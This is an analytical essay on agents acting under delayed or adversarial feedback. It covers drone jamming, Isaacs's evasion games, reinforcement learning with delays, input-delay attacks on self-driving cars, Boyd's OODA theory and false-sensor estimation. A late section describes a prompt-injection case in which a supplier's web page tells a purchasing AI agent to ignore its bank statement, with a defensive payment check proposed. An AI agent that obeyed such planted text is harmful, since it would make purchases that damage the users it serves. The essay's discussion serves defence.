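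A third response is to have the drone do the pilot's task itself. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, describes Ukrainian strike drones with a range of 30 to 200 km that use AI guidance to home in on a target partly by themselves. They cost thousands of dollars each and resist jamming much better than earlier models. Analysts counted 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, but the hit rate can't be calculated without the number launched. Homing restores feedback about the target's location, but if the link is lost, nobody can call the drone off when the target turns out to be the wrong one.

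### Choosing what to do after losing contact

An agent that loses contact can continue, hold, withdraw or pay for another channel, and its designer should settle the choice beforehand.

Continuing without feedback makes sense if the agent can finish the task within its step allowance. A drone that loses its video two seconds from a stationary target should probably keep flying. If the target is moving, the allowance must account for the target's movement as well as the drone's drift.

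Holding still works when the agent's error does not grow while it waits. A ground robot can stop until the jamming ends, but a winged aircraft has to keep moving. An agent that repeats its last command instead of holding still may also keep moving, as an aircraft in a turn would keep turning indefinitely. The agent also needs enough power to wait, because an opponent may be willing to jam until the agent's battery runs out.

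The steps an agent takes to withdraw count toward its limit, since it must take them without feedback too. If it can act blind for twelve steps and needs five to reach safety, it must turn back after the seventh at the latest. If it waits until the twelfth for contact to return, it can neither continue nor withdraw safely. But if the agent always withdraws when it loses feedback, an opponent who discovers this can turn it away at will by running a jammer.

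Whether another channel is worth buying depends on how badly the opponent has damaged the first. If 30 km of fibre adds $1,000 to the price of the $350 radio drone, the fibre drone costs 3.9 times as much and must succeed 3.9 times as often to match its cost per hit. If jamming has cut the radio drone's success rate to 10%, the fibre drone must reach 39%. At the old fibre price of $4 per kilometre, 13% would have been enough. This comparison leaves out the pilots' time and the value of hitting a target before it escapes, both of which favour the more reliable drone. It also treats the price of fibre as fixed, but both armies buy much of their fibre from the same Chinese suppliers, so each army's orders raise the price for the other.

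## Allowing for feedback that arrives late

An agent that knows how late its observations are can often make up for the delay by remembering what it has done since. Suppose a helmsman's ship is 8 metres to the right of its course. He sees his position one step late, and at every step he steers back by the full distance he sees. His first correction puts the ship on course, but he still sees the old error of 8 metres, so he corrects again and ends up 8 metres to the left. He swings from side to side indefinitely, even though every reading is accurate. If he instead subtracts the correction he has already made from the reading, he gets zero and leaves the wheel alone.

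The agent generally starts from its last observation and adds the known effects of its actions since then, much as a controller with a model does when it loses contact. An agent whose feedback arrives five steps late is always in the same position as one that lost contact five steps ago, so its lag has to fit within its step allowance.

An agent can allow for the lag by remembering its own actions if the world is passive, but an opponent can change course within the lag, and the agent's memory of its own actions doesn't show where he went. If he moves at speed v and the lag is L, he may be anywhere within a distance vL of where the agent last saw him. A lorry last seen three minutes ago doing 60 km/h could be anywhere within 3 km, which in open country is an area of 28 km². After six minutes, the area is 113 km².

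A filter can narrow this down if the driver is driving normally, because his past turns are a fair guide to his next ones. Washburn's *An Introduction to Evasion Games* (1971) points out that filtering theory normally treats the source of the noise as impartial. A driver who knows that someone is predicting his movements can turn just when he is predicted to go straight.

### Defending two sites

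Suppose an attacker alternates between two sites, spending τ hours at each, and a defender moves to wherever the attack was last seen. The defender's lag L, which includes his travel time, is no longer than τ. After each switch he spends L hours at the wrong site and the remaining τ − L hours at the right one, so he is at the right site for a share

1 − L/τ

of the time. If the attacker switches every six hours and the lag is two hours, the defender is in the right place 67% of the time. With a lag of four hours this falls to 33%. Staying at one site would have given him 50%, so once L exceeds τ/2 he does worse by following accurate reports than by ignoring them.

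He can escape easily because strict alternation is predictable. Even if he knows only that his reports are usually out of date, he can go to the opposite site from where the attack was last seen and be right a fraction L/τ of the time. If he works out the timetable, he can set off early and meet every attack.

The defender has no such escape from an attacker who watches him. Suppose the attacker takes M hours to notice the defender's arrival and switch sites. Each site he attacks is then undefended for L hours and defended for M, so the defender is at the right site for M/(L + M) of the time. If L is four hours and M is one, that is 20%. Staying put doesn't help the defender, because the attacker will settle at the other site. Going to the opposite site from the last report has the same result. Boyd's claims about tempo rest on comparing the two sides' lags in this way.

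The defender can still get back to 50% by choosing his site with a coin toss at least once every M hours. The attacker's information is then always older than the last toss, so he can't use it to work out where the defender is now. The attacker can likewise make the defender's reports useless by tossing a coin at least once every L hours, and the defender is then in the right place half the time whatever he does. So if each side can change its position within the other's lag, neither gains anything from watching. This assumes that both sides can move as often as they need to. If the defender needs four hours to move his equipment and the attacker can move every hour, the attacker has the advantage.

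### The bomber and the battleship

In *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, written in the 1950s, the mathematician Rufus Isaacs studied a game in which one side must act on an out-of-date view of the other. The crew of a battleship in mid-ocean knows that an enemy bomber is overhead. The bomber has one bomb and perfect aim, but the bomb explodes some time after the bomber last sees the ship. The ship's crew does not know when the bomb is falling, and the bomber can watch the ship for any length of time before releasing the bomb.

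If the ship knew when the bomb would be released, it could pick a random point within reach and sail there, and the bomber could only guess where. Because it doesn't know, it has to stay unpredictable all the time. Isaacs explains that this is hard because the ship can reach the edge of the area within its reach only by sailing straight, so it must often sail straight to be equally likely to end up anywhere in that area. But a bomber that sees it sailing straight can wait a little and extrapolate its course.

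Washburn shows that "moving around at random" does not solve the problem either. He replaces the ship with a train on a straight track. If the train picks a random speed and holds it for the whole lag, the attacker can measure the speed and is certain to hit the train. If the train picks a new speed very often, the changes cancel out and it stays close to where it was. When the weapon covers half the track the train can reach during the lag, the best compromise Washburn found is to run at full speed and reverse at random moments, a little over twice per lag on average. The attacker then succeeds about two times in three, compared with one in two if the train could make every point equally likely.

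Isaacs simplified the ocean to a row of points. At each step the ship must hop one point left or right, and the bomber sees its position a fixed number of steps late. If that number is odd, aiming at the last seen position always misses, because an odd number of hops can't bring the ship back to the same point.

The bomber therefore has to choose between the points to the left and right of the last sighting. If it always chose the left one, a ship that learned this would always go right. If the ship went left 60% of the time, the bomber could aim left and hit 60% of the time. Each side's best choice is to toss a fair coin. This is a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. The value of the game, the chance of a hit when both sides play as well as possible, is 1/2.

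### Why the value at two steps is 0.38

With a lag of two steps, the ship can be at three points: where it was last seen, or two steps to either side. Ideally each would have a probability of 1/3, but the ship can't keep this up. Isaacs finds that, after certain turns, it would have to go straight on with certainty. The bomber could wait for such a turn, divide its aim between the two points left, and hit at least half the time.

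Suppose instead that the ship turns back with probability x at every step and otherwise carries on in the same direction. Three things can happen over the next two steps:

- It carries on twice and ends up two points ahead, with probability (1 − x)².
- It turns and then carries on, ending up two points behind, with probability x(1 − x).
- It returns to where it was, either by carrying on and then turning or by turning twice, with probability (1 − x)x + x² = x.

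The bomber will aim at the likeliest point. This is never the one behind, because x(1 − x) is smaller than x. If the ship turns more often, it is likelier to be back where it was, and if it turns less often, it is likelier to be two points ahead. The ship does best when these are equal, so

x = (1 − x)², or x² − 3x + 1 = 0,

and the solution between 0 and 1 is x = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. The three probabilities are then 38.2% ahead, 38.2% in the middle and 23.6% behind, which add up to 100%. Against this ship, a bomber that aims at the last seen position does as well as it possibly can, so the rule against aiming there holds only for odd lags.

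This shows that the ship can hold the bomber to 38.2%. Proving that the bomber can get that much against every possible ship is harder. Lester Dubins did it first, in 1953, and Isaacs and Samuel Karlin found a separate proof. In 1967 Ferguson gave explicit instructions for the bomber in *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag*. At almost every step, the bomber releases the bomb with some small probability, aiming with equal probability at the ship's present position or at the point two steps ahead. If the ship next moves straight on, the move after that must take it to one of those two points. If the ship keeps turning back to avoid this, it shuttles between two points, and any bomb aimed at its present position will hit. Ferguson chose the release probabilities so that the bomber does about equally well either way.

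The bomber can get arbitrarily close to 38.2% but never reach it. Washburn explains that waiting a little longer before releasing the bomb always helps the bomber, but if it waits forever, it never hits the target.

### Longer lags

The three-step game was still unsolved when Goodson (1983) reviewed the problem in *Near-Optimal Finite Solutions to the Three and Four Step Discrete Evasion Games*. Ferguson had placed its value between 0.284 and 0.294, and Joseph Bram later lowered the upper limit to 0.28903. For four steps, Goodson found a strategy that holds the bomber to 0.23734, slightly better than Washburn's.

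| Steps of lag | Chance of a hit if the ship knows when the bomb is released | Chance of a hit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 38.2% |
| 3 | 25% | Between 28.4% and 28.9% |
| 4 | 20% | At most 23.7% |

Each extra step of lag hurts the bomber less than the one before. At lags of two and three steps, the bomber recovers part of the loss by choosing when to attack.

With a delay of three steps, the ship seems to need a long memory. In Bram's strategy, the ship's chance of turning depends on how many steps ago it last turned, however long ago that was. It is odd that this helps, because the bomber has seen all those moves too. Ferguson reports a conjecture that no strategy with limited memory is the best possible.

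The ship gains little from remembering its earlier moves. If it turns back one time in three, whatever it did before, it holds the bomber's chance of a hit to 8/27, or 29.6%, which is at most 1.2 percentage points worse than the best possible play. An agent evading an observer who sees its moves late can get most of the benefit from a simple random rule, provided the opponent can't predict the random numbers.

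The target's room to manoeuvre matters much more. Ferguson also solved the two-step game on a honeycomb, where the ship can go three ways from every point, and the chance of a hit drops from 38% to 17%. A late observer does better when the target has few routes. On a single supply road like the one into Kursk, a drone pilot can tell roughly where to look even from an old sighting.

An observer whose information arrives late can also cover more of the possibilities. By Washburn's figures, a bomber with a two-step lag that can drop two bombs at once hits 75% of the time if the ship decides whether to turn based only on its last move. The ship's best reply is then to turn half the time.

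### Learning agents with delayed observations

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Its standard methods assume that the agent sees the current state of its surroundings before it acts. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) sets out the usual remedy for an agent that sees the state Δ steps late. The agent treats the old state and its own last Δ actions together as one larger state. If S is the set of original states and A the set of actions, the new set of states is

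S × A^Δ.

This is the helmsman's method in general form. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) traces it to work by Altman and Nain in 1992. What happens next depends only on the larger state and the agent's action, as ordinary learning methods require. The agent can also calculate a belief, which is a probability for each state its surroundings might be in now.

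The remedy doesn't recover the missing observations. If a gust of wind can push the agent off course, the agent can allow for possible gusts but can't know whether one has just come. Remembering its own actions would not help Isaacs's bomber find the ship, because nothing the bomber does before the explosion moves the ship. The remedy also relies on the surroundings changing according to fixed probabilities, so if an opponent changes his habits after training, the agent's beliefs about where he is will be wrong.

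The larger state also requires more computation. With 100 original states and four possible actions, a delay of five steps gives 100 × 4⁵, or about 100,000 combinations, and a delay of ten steps gives about 105 million. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), researchers try to avoid this by training the agent to compress its history into a short summary.

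### When the delay varies

Most earlier methods assume a constant delay, but when delays vary at random, observations can arrive in bunches or out of order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) converts random delays into an equivalent constant one so that existing methods apply. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025) argue that planning for a fixed upper limit is too cautious, because the actual delay is often much shorter. Their agent instead prepares a table of future actions for a range of possible delays.

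An opponent makes it harder to choose how much delay the agent should plan for. If the agent always plans for the longest delay, the opponent can keep it acting on old information by causing an occasional long delay. If the agent adapts to recent delays, the opponent can keep them short until a long one would do the most damage.

An agent's observations can also be delayed by different amounts. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, studied teams of agents in simulated games, where an agent might see one neighbour as it was a step ago and another as it was three steps ago. Standard methods did much worse under these delays. Fu and colleagues trained an additional model to reconstruct what each agent would have seen without them, and in some cases the teams then did about as well as teams with no delay. They trained the model by comparing its reconstructions with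 the true, undelayed observations, and they drew the delays from set probability distributions. An agent whose opponent chooses the delays could not count on having the undelayed observations for training, or on the delays following a set distribution.

### When an adversary chooses the delay

An adversary can do harm just by delaying rewards. In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) attacked Q-learning, a common method in which the agent learns to estimate the value of each action. Even crude delays were very effective at making the agent learn a poor policy. Sarkar and colleagues also tested a defence, but it did not stop attacks that delayed the rewards while keeping them in order.

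Mathematical guarantees, including limits on regret, exist for some adversarial delays, but they cover a milder problem. In *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026), the adversary fixes every delay before the game starts and can delay only the agent's losses. The agent still sees its state and actions.

In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to choose when to delay a simulated self-driving car's inputs and which input to delay. The car had two kinds of input, a front camera and a set of numbers describing its motion and planned route. At each step, the attacker could replace one of the two with a genuine reading from a fixed number of steps earlier, but it could do this only a limited number of times. Against one driving policy, it caused more than twice as many collisions as the strongest rival attack, with 17.8% fewer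 attempts.

An attack can succeed without careful timing. Xiong and Chang cite an earlier attack that used a delay schedule set in advance and led to collisions in 97% of cases. Timing helps an attacker who can interfere only a few times before being caught or running out of opportunities. Xiong and Chang's own attacker had better information than many real ones would, because it saw the car's undelayed inputs and the action the car was about to take. The driving policy was fixed, so it could not learn from the attacks.

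The old readings are hard to detect because each one is real and looks normal by itself. Xiong and Chang explain that systems that combine sensor readings usually match them by timestamp and don't check whether their contents come from the same moment. If an old reading keeps its true timestamp, the car can tell how old it is and use it to estimate the present situation, but if the attacker changes the timestamp, the car treats the reading as current and the delay becomes a falsification. A designer can guard against this by having each sensor cryptographically sign its readings and timestamps. The attacker can still hold a reading back, but he can't pass it off as new unless he has access to the sensor's key or clock.

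## Deciding whether to act faster: Boyd's theory and its critics

An agent that acts on late information can do worse than one that ignores it, so each side in a conflict has a reason to make the other side's information late. John Boyd built a theory of war on this idea. Soldiers and managers often reduce it to the rule that the side with the faster decision loop wins. In his briefings, Boyd makes a subtler claim that is easier to defend but harder to test.

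### What Boyd claimed

Boyd's theory began with aircraft. After retiring from the US Air Force in 1975, he did some work for NASA on why manned flight simulators gave different results from mock air combat. Richards (2013), in *John Boyd, Conceptual Spiral, and the meaning of life*, traces the term "fast transient" to a 1976 briefing in which Boyd tried to explain this difference and the result of a fly-off between two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17. A fast transient is a quick change from one manoeuvre to another. A fighter that can lose and regain speed quickly while turning tightly can make a pursuer overshoot.

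Boyd extended the idea to all conflict in *Patterns of Conflict*, a briefing he revised for years. The August 1987 version is included in his *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), published two decades after his death. In orientation, the second step of his OODA loop, people draw on culture, heredity, past experience and new information to form a picture of what is going on. Boyd called it the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act.

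Boyd's central claim is that a side operating inside its adversary's loop prevents the adversary from forming an accurate picture of events. The adversary is like the defender who kept arriving after the attacker had switched sites. After a few such mistakes, he no longer knows which reports to act on, and he overreacts to some threats and neglects others.

Boyd wanted commanders to compress their own time and stretch out the adversary's. They can do the second without acting faster. Boyd recommended clouding or distorting the adversary's observations, and his description of blitzkrieg includes false messages and fake orders, so denial and falsification were part of the theory from early on.

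### Speed and quickness

In *Speed versus Quickness*, Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, distinguishes raw speed from what Boyd came to call quickness. Spinney imagines two sides, A and B. A spends months persuading B that it will attack at one place, checks that B believes it, and then attacks at another. B normally decides and moves faster than A, but it hurries to the wrong place. Spinney says Boyd would have called A the quicker side because A controlled the pace of events.

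His historical example is the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies used a phantom army to persuade the Germans that the landing would come at the Pas-de-Calais, and they learned from decoded German messages that the deception was working. The Germans held back their armoured reserves long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead, even though German units reacted faster than Allied ones on the battlefield.

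Acting fast on a false belief is most dangerous when the action is hard to undo. When it is easy to undo, a faster force can still recover sooner than a slower one. Suppose two reserves start 100 km from the real landing and drive directly away from it for two days. The faster one covers 50 km a day, so it ends up 200 km from the landing and needs four days to reach it. The slower one covers 25 km a day, so it ends up 150 km away but needs six days. If air attacks hold both to 20 km a day on the way back, however, the faster reserve needs ten days and the slower one seven and a half.

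Six months after Normandy, the Germans surprised the Allies in the Ardennes. In Spinney's account, the Allies had come to depend on their insight into German thinking, but the Germans organised the offensive over secure land lines.

Spinney's idea of quickness makes the theory hard to test. If the quicker side is the one that controlled events, the winner will nearly always turn out to have been quicker, whatever it did. A test would require predicting what the adversary will wrongly believe and for roughly how long. The Allies could do some of this before Normandy because they were reading German messages. Few of the other cases people cite in support of Boyd offer anything similar.

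### Why the loop is not a circle

Popular drawings of the OODA loop show four steps in a ring. Grant Hammond, who edited the book of Boyd's briefings, points out that Boyd never drew it that way. Boyd's own diagram dates from 1995. A printing error cut off part of it in the book, so Air University Press included the full diagram in its *Errata*.

In the diagram, observation feeds orientation, orientation feeds decision, decision feeds action, and results return to observation. Boyd also drew two other arrows from orientation, both labelled "implicit guidance and control". One goes straight to action, bypassing decision, as when a driver sees a child step off the kerb and brakes before considering any alternatives. The other goes back to observation, because what people believe affects where they look. For example, a driver who is sure she is on the right road stops checking the signs.

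This second arrow helps a deceiver because an agent who believes one false thing may ignore evidence against it. The deceiver then doesn't have to forge every channel. Colonel Wachtel had accurate radio fixes on his V-1s but dismissed them because he trusted the spies in London, so getting the fixes faster would not have helped him.

Boyd also labelled decision "hypothesis" and action "test". An action can show an agent whether its picture of the situation is right, but only if the agent waits for the result.

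Defenders often say that critics attacked the simple circle and overlooked this richer version. Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* makes this reply to Army officers who wanted to retire the loop. The reply is fair to critics writing today, but those writing before 1995 had only the four-step version to go on, and Boyd caused much of the confusion himself. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post sympathetic to him, says that he was still describing four steps in sequence in 1989. Richards turned Boyd's pencil draft of the diagram into a computer graphic. He reports, on the site that carries Spinney's essay, that Boyd had used "OODA loop" by itself on only five of his 319 earlier slides and had defined it on none of them.

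### How the Marine Corps adopted the theory

Boyd saw a problem with telling a whole army to act faster. A platoon can observe and respond in minutes, but a theatre commander needs longer because there is far more to take in. The army may lose cohesion if each platoon acts at its own pace, but platoons that wait for orders can act only as fast as the commander does.

He took his solution from the German army. A superior tells a subordinate what to achieve and lets him decide how. Everyone also knows where the main effort (the *Schwerpunkt*) is, so subordinates' fast decisions still serve their superiors' slower plan. This also protects an army whose communications are under attack, because a lieutenant who knows what his colonel wants can carry on when the radio fails. But Boyd quotes the German general Günther Blumentritt, who said the system depended on officers with the same long training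 and way of thinking. Boyd agreed that without a common outlook, superiors can't both give subordinates this freedom and keep the army's actions coherent.

These ideas became part of manoeuvre warfare, in which commanders try to defeat an enemy by disrupting his ability to respond instead of wearing down his forces. Hammond's introduction to Boyd's briefings credits Boyd, General Al Gray and Colonel Mike Wyly with much of the work of getting the US Marine Corps to adopt it. For five years Boyd taught it to every officer on the Corps's Basic Course at Quantico.

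The Corps's manual *Warfighting* describes war as uncertain, fluid, disorderly, violent and full of friction, as Price (2023) summarises it in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*. Clausewitz would have recognised most of that list, but Boyd added the aim of making the enemy suffer more of the uncertainty and disorder than one's own side. Price reads one of Boyd's slides as a scale of effects, from uncertainty and doubt through mistrust and confusion to panic and chaos. He suggests that planners who cannot make an enemy collapse can aim for doubt, which is enough to slow the enemy's orientation. The slide only lists the effects, so the idea that each leads to the next is Price's interpretation.

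Price quotes the American joint forces' doctrine manual on planning, which says that commanders may sometimes find it advantageous to operate "at a reduced pace".

### Three victories and their other causes

The best-known argument for the theory comes from the air war over Korea. *Agility wins* (2010), an article from the American operations research society INFORMS, gives the popular version. American F-86s consistently beat MiG-15s, and Boyd concluded that armament, speed, manoeuvrability and pilot training could not explain it. The F-86's cockpit gave its pilot a much wider view, so he had a better idea of where his opponent was and might go next.

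The article puts Boyd's birth seven years too early and wrongly traces the loop's origin to Korea. *Opportunity Lost* (Brown, 2021) reproduces a handwritten note in which Boyd says the loop came from work on the YF-16 and YF-17. Boyd did list the F-86 among his examples in *Patterns of Conflict*, but he was applying his theory to a war that had ended more than twenty years earlier.

Even if the story is accurate, a wide view gives a pilot a better feedback channel, so the pilot may win without deciding any faster. Fast transients also depend partly on the aircraft. Hammond puts the American kill ratio against MiGs at ten to one in Korea and close to one to one in Vietnam, but such ratios combine the effects of aircraft, weapons, training and tactics. If better training had doubled the Korean ratio and better gunsights had doubled it again, other factors would account for only a factor of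 2.5. To separate the causes, someone would have to compare fights in which the pilots exchanged aircraft.

Boyd also cited Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The main German attack came through the Ardennes while the best Allied forces were advancing into Belgium. Like side B in Spinney's example, the Allies had moved promptly to the wrong place. This fits Boyd's theory, but the Germans could have achieved the same surprise even if both sides had decided equally fast.

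In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist*, the retired Air Force intelligence officer Rob Ehlers offers another explanation. German commanders had long tried to win quickly by encircling and destroying enemy armies, which required rapid movement. Ehlers thinks the disruption of enemy headquarters and supplies, which Boyd considered central, tended to be a by-product of that movement.

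Boyd's slides list twelve successful blitzkriegs and five unsuccessful ones, from Poland in 1939 to the Middle East in 1973. This 71% success rate means little without a matching count of slow offensives. If seven in ten of those also succeeded, speed made no visible difference. The rate also depends on how Boyd divided the wars into entries. Russia accounts for six of the seventeen, three successes and three failures, and the German army did not abandon its methods between the summer of 1941 and the following winter. The Strategy Bridge attributes the failures in Russia to overconfidence combined with bad planning, intelligence and supply.

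One of the successes is the Soviet conquest of Manchuria in August 1945, which Richards describes as a case of operating inside the Japanese loops. The conquest took only eleven days, but the Soviets also had more than 5,000 tanks and nearly 30,000 guns and rocket launchers, and they attacked months before the Japanese thought an attack was likely.

The 1991 Gulf War has the same problem. Hammond reports that military commanders and news anchors credited the victory over Iraq to "getting inside the enemy's decision cycle", which pleased Boyd. The Strategy Bridge lists other causes, including far superior ground forces, sustained bombing, and Iraqi troops' poorer training and equipment. It finds some of Boyd's ideas in the air campaign, where aircraft avoided Iraqi strengths and attacked weaknesses, but says that close synchronisation governed the ground offensive.

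The coalition bombed for more than five weeks before starting its ground offensive, which took only four of the war's 43 days. Its advantage was so large that it would probably have won at a slower tempo too, though perhaps with heavier losses.

### Robinson's charge and the replies

In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), the Australian author Stephen Robinson argues that Boyd based manoeuvre warfare on dishonest history. German generals had written flattering accounts of their own army, and the British theorist Basil Liddell Hart had claimed credit for inspiring blitzkrieg. Boyd could not have known at first how unreliable these sources were. But in 1979 and 1980 he and his associates questioned two of the generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, whose answers contradicted many of the group's assumptions. Robinson accuses Boyd of ignoring their answers. According to a review in *Strategic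 Studies Quarterly*, Robinson also claims that manoeuvre warfare in practice was simply attrition.

Brown, a Marine officer who has written a book on Boyd, replies that Robinson relied on a 1978 talk, which Boyd gave before he met the generals. Boyd's papers contain 33 versions of the slides for *Patterns of Conflict*, several from after the meetings, and 44 later versions of his other briefings. Boyd had little respect for Liddell Hart either. Around 1986 he told congressional staff that Liddell Hart's book was "a lot of garbage", and in a 1989 talk he named Liddell Hart six times and Clausewitz 46 times.

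Brown's evidence answers the point about Liddell Hart and shows that Robinson had too little evidence to accuse Boyd of deliberately misleading people, but it does not show that Boyd changed his mind about the Germans. In his August 1987 slides, Boyd still claimed that they repeatedly operated inside their adversaries' loops. He may have qualified this when he spoke, but Brown gives no example. Brown also accepts that the generals' answers raise valid questions about the theory. The Strategy Bridge agrees with Robinson that Boyd should have revised the theory, but rejects Robinson's conclusion that it is useless.

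Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer who wrote the most detailed study of Boyd's ideas, defends Boyd differently. Price quotes Osinga as denying that "superior speed in command and control" is the essence of the theory. Osinga and Brown have since written a book together, *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025), so their defences are not entirely independent.

Osinga's reply answers the objection that a commander who acts quickly but foolishly will still lose. But it gives up the part of the theory that commanders could most easily use. A commander can time how long his staff takes to issue an order, but he has no comparable measure of how badly he has disrupted the enemy's orientation. Anyone who relies on being "inside the enemy's loop" should therefore be able to name something the enemy is doing wrong as a result.

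### When acting faster hurts

Acting sooner usually means acting on less information. Suppose a commander must decide whether a bridge is safe to cross. She gets one report an hour, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If she acts on the first report, she is right 80% of the time. If she waits for three and follows the majority, she is right 89.6% of the time. Let C be the extra cost of a wrong decision and d the cost of each hour's delay. Waiting two more hours is worthwhile if

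0.096 × C > 2d,

which means that an hour's delay must cost less than about 5% of what a mistake would cost. If an enemy column will reach the bridge within the hour, she should probably act on the first report. If nobody else is heading there, she should wait. But if a single opponent writes all three reports, waiting for the second and third gains her nothing.

An agent can also act again before it has seen the result of its last action. The helmsman who corrected twice for the same error sent his ship off course this way. Even when the agent doesn't overcorrect, it can't easily tell which of several overlapping changes worked.

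Speed can also exhaust an agent's own side. Suppose an armoured column advances 50 km a day with fuel for three days, while its supply trucks manage 30 km a day. The column stops after 150 km and waits two days for fuel in a place where the enemy can find it. Over the five days it has averaged 30 km a day, the same as the trucks. The dash may still be worthwhile if it captures a bridge that the enemy would have blown up on the fourth day.

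A slower opponent may be counting on this exhaustion. Price points out that insurgents can hold the initiative at a lower tempo by surviving until the other side gives up. An army that wins every fight more quickly may still lose public support before the insurgents run out of fighters.

Speed also does not correct a wrong idea of what the war is about. American-led forces defeated the Iraqi army and occupied the country within three weeks in 2003, but The Strategy Bridge attributes the main failure to policymakers who expected a short war and a population that would welcome Western-style democracy.

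### When the opponent supplies the observations

Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, apply Boyd's loop to AI agents that read web pages and use software tools. A fighter pilot inside an adversary's loop acted on current information while the adversary was still dealing with the previous situation. An AI agent's adversary may have written the page the agent is reading. Raghavan and Schneier conclude that the loop's speed is "irrelevant when the adversary controls your sensors and actuators". They add that a faster loop leaves less time for verification, and that a designer can choose only two of fast, smart and secure.

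They are wrong to suggest that Boyd did not take untrustworthy observations into account. He recommended distorting an enemy's observations, and in 1995 he also wrote that people cannot learn to deal with unfamiliar events without comparing "competing independent channels of information". But their objection counts against the popular rule that the side with the faster loop wins.

If the adversary controls everything the agent observes, acting faster is harmful, not just irrelevant. In the earlier calculation of a crew correcting its aim from biased reports, three corrections left a perfectly aimed weapon 3.5 km short. A crew that corrects daily reaches that error in three days, while one that corrects weekly takes three weeks. The faster crew is less accurate until both have settled on the same wrong point.

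The conclusion changes when the adversary controls only some channels. Suppose a software agent buys spare parts whenever a supplier's web page shows a discount. The supplier has forged the discounts and charges the full price. An hourly bank statement, which the supplier can't alter, shows what the agent really paid. If the agent buys once a minute, it can make 60 bad purchases before the statement arrives, and if it buys every ten minutes, it makes six. If T is the time until the next independent check and τ the time between actions, the number of bad actions is about

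T/τ.

The damage doubles if the agent acts twice as often and halves if it gets the statement twice as often. Speed therefore still matters when the adversary controls only some of the feedback, and the agent benefits from speeding up the channel its adversary can't reach. It can also cap its spending between statements, so that buying more often no longer increases the possible loss. All this assumes the agent believes the statement over the web page when the two conflict.

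That assumption is risky for a language model, because an adversary could use a prompt injection on the supplier's page to tell the agent to disregard the bank statement. Forging one channel would then also give the adversary influence over how the agent reads the others. A separate program could compare each charge with the price on the order and block further payments when they differ. It would be harder to subvert because it reads only numbers and doesn't follow instructions in the text.

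The agent could compare prices and draft orders at full speed and wait for this check only before paying. Raghavan and Schneier, by contrast, assume that a smart and secure agent has to check everything slowly. The supplier could still exploit the wait before payment, for example by offering a real discount that expires before the check is complete.

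## Counting how many false sensors an agent can tolerate

The software agent that bought spare parts knew which one of its channels the supplier could not reach. Agents often know less than that. For example, an agent may have good reason to think that an opponent controls at most two of its sensors, but not know which two. Whether it can still work out the truth depends on how many sensors it has and how much their readings overlap.

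Suppose five perfectly accurate thermometers hang in the same tank. If an opponent controls two of them, the other three still show the true temperature, so the agent can trust whichever reading at least three thermometers share. If the opponent controls three, he can set them all to the same false temperature, and the agent will believe it. In general, when each of p sensors can determine the state alone, the agent can recover the true state as long as fewer than p/2 sensors are false.

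Detecting that some reading is false is easier than correcting it. If the opponent sets four of five thermometers to the same false temperature, the fifth disagrees, so the agent knows that at least one reading is false but not which. With five sensors, the agent can correct up to two false ones and detect that something is wrong when up to four are false. Detection is useful if the agent can respond safely, such as by turning off the heater, although an opponent who controls one thermometer can then turn the heater off at will.

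These counts are of little use if the opponent can capture several sensors at once. If five thermometers report through the same network box, he can capture all five by capturing the box, much as MI5 controlled all of Germany's agents in Britain.

### When each sensor shows only part of the state

Suppose two power lines carry loads x and y, and the agent has three meters, which read x, y and x + y. The true loads are 3 and 5, so the meters should read 3, 5 and 8. An opponent changes the first reading to 5. The agent now sees 5, 5 and 8, which can't all be right. If it assumes that one meter is false, it has three possible explanations:

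- The first meter is false, and the loads are 3 and 5.
- The second meter is false, and the loads are 5 and 3.
- The third meter is false, and the loads are 5 and 5.

Fewer than half the meters are false, but the agent still can't recover the truth.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the exact condition for systems that change according to linear equations. The agent can correct q false sensors if and only if more than 2q sensors would read differently between any two possible states.

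To see why, suppose only 2q sensors distinguish state 1 from state 2. In state 1, the opponent could make q of them read as they would in state 2. In state 2, he could make the other q read as they would in state 1. The agent would receive identical readings in both cases, so it could not determine by any method which state it was in. In the example, loads of 3 and 5 differ from loads of 5 and 5 on only two meters, which is too few to correct even one false reading.

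A fourth meter that reads x − y would solve the problem, because any two states would then differ on at least three meters. The new meter would show −2, and the remaining readings would agree only if the agent discarded the first meter.

Fawzi and colleagues write the condition as

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0.

Here z is the difference between two states, A moves the state forward one step, C converts a state into sensor readings, T is the number of steps, and supp is the set of sensors whose readings differ. Later readings can help because some differences take time to appear. For example, a sensor that measures only a car's position can't distinguish a fast car from a slow one until the second reading. If the state consists of n quantities, readings after the first n steps don't increase the number of false sensors the agent can correct.

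An agent needs half as much redundancy to detect false sensors as to correct them. According to *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025), undetectable attacks on up to k sensors are ruled out if the system remains observable after the removal of any k sensors, meaning that the remaining sensors still determine the state. Correcting q false sensors requires the system to remain observable after the removal of any 2q, according to the review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025).

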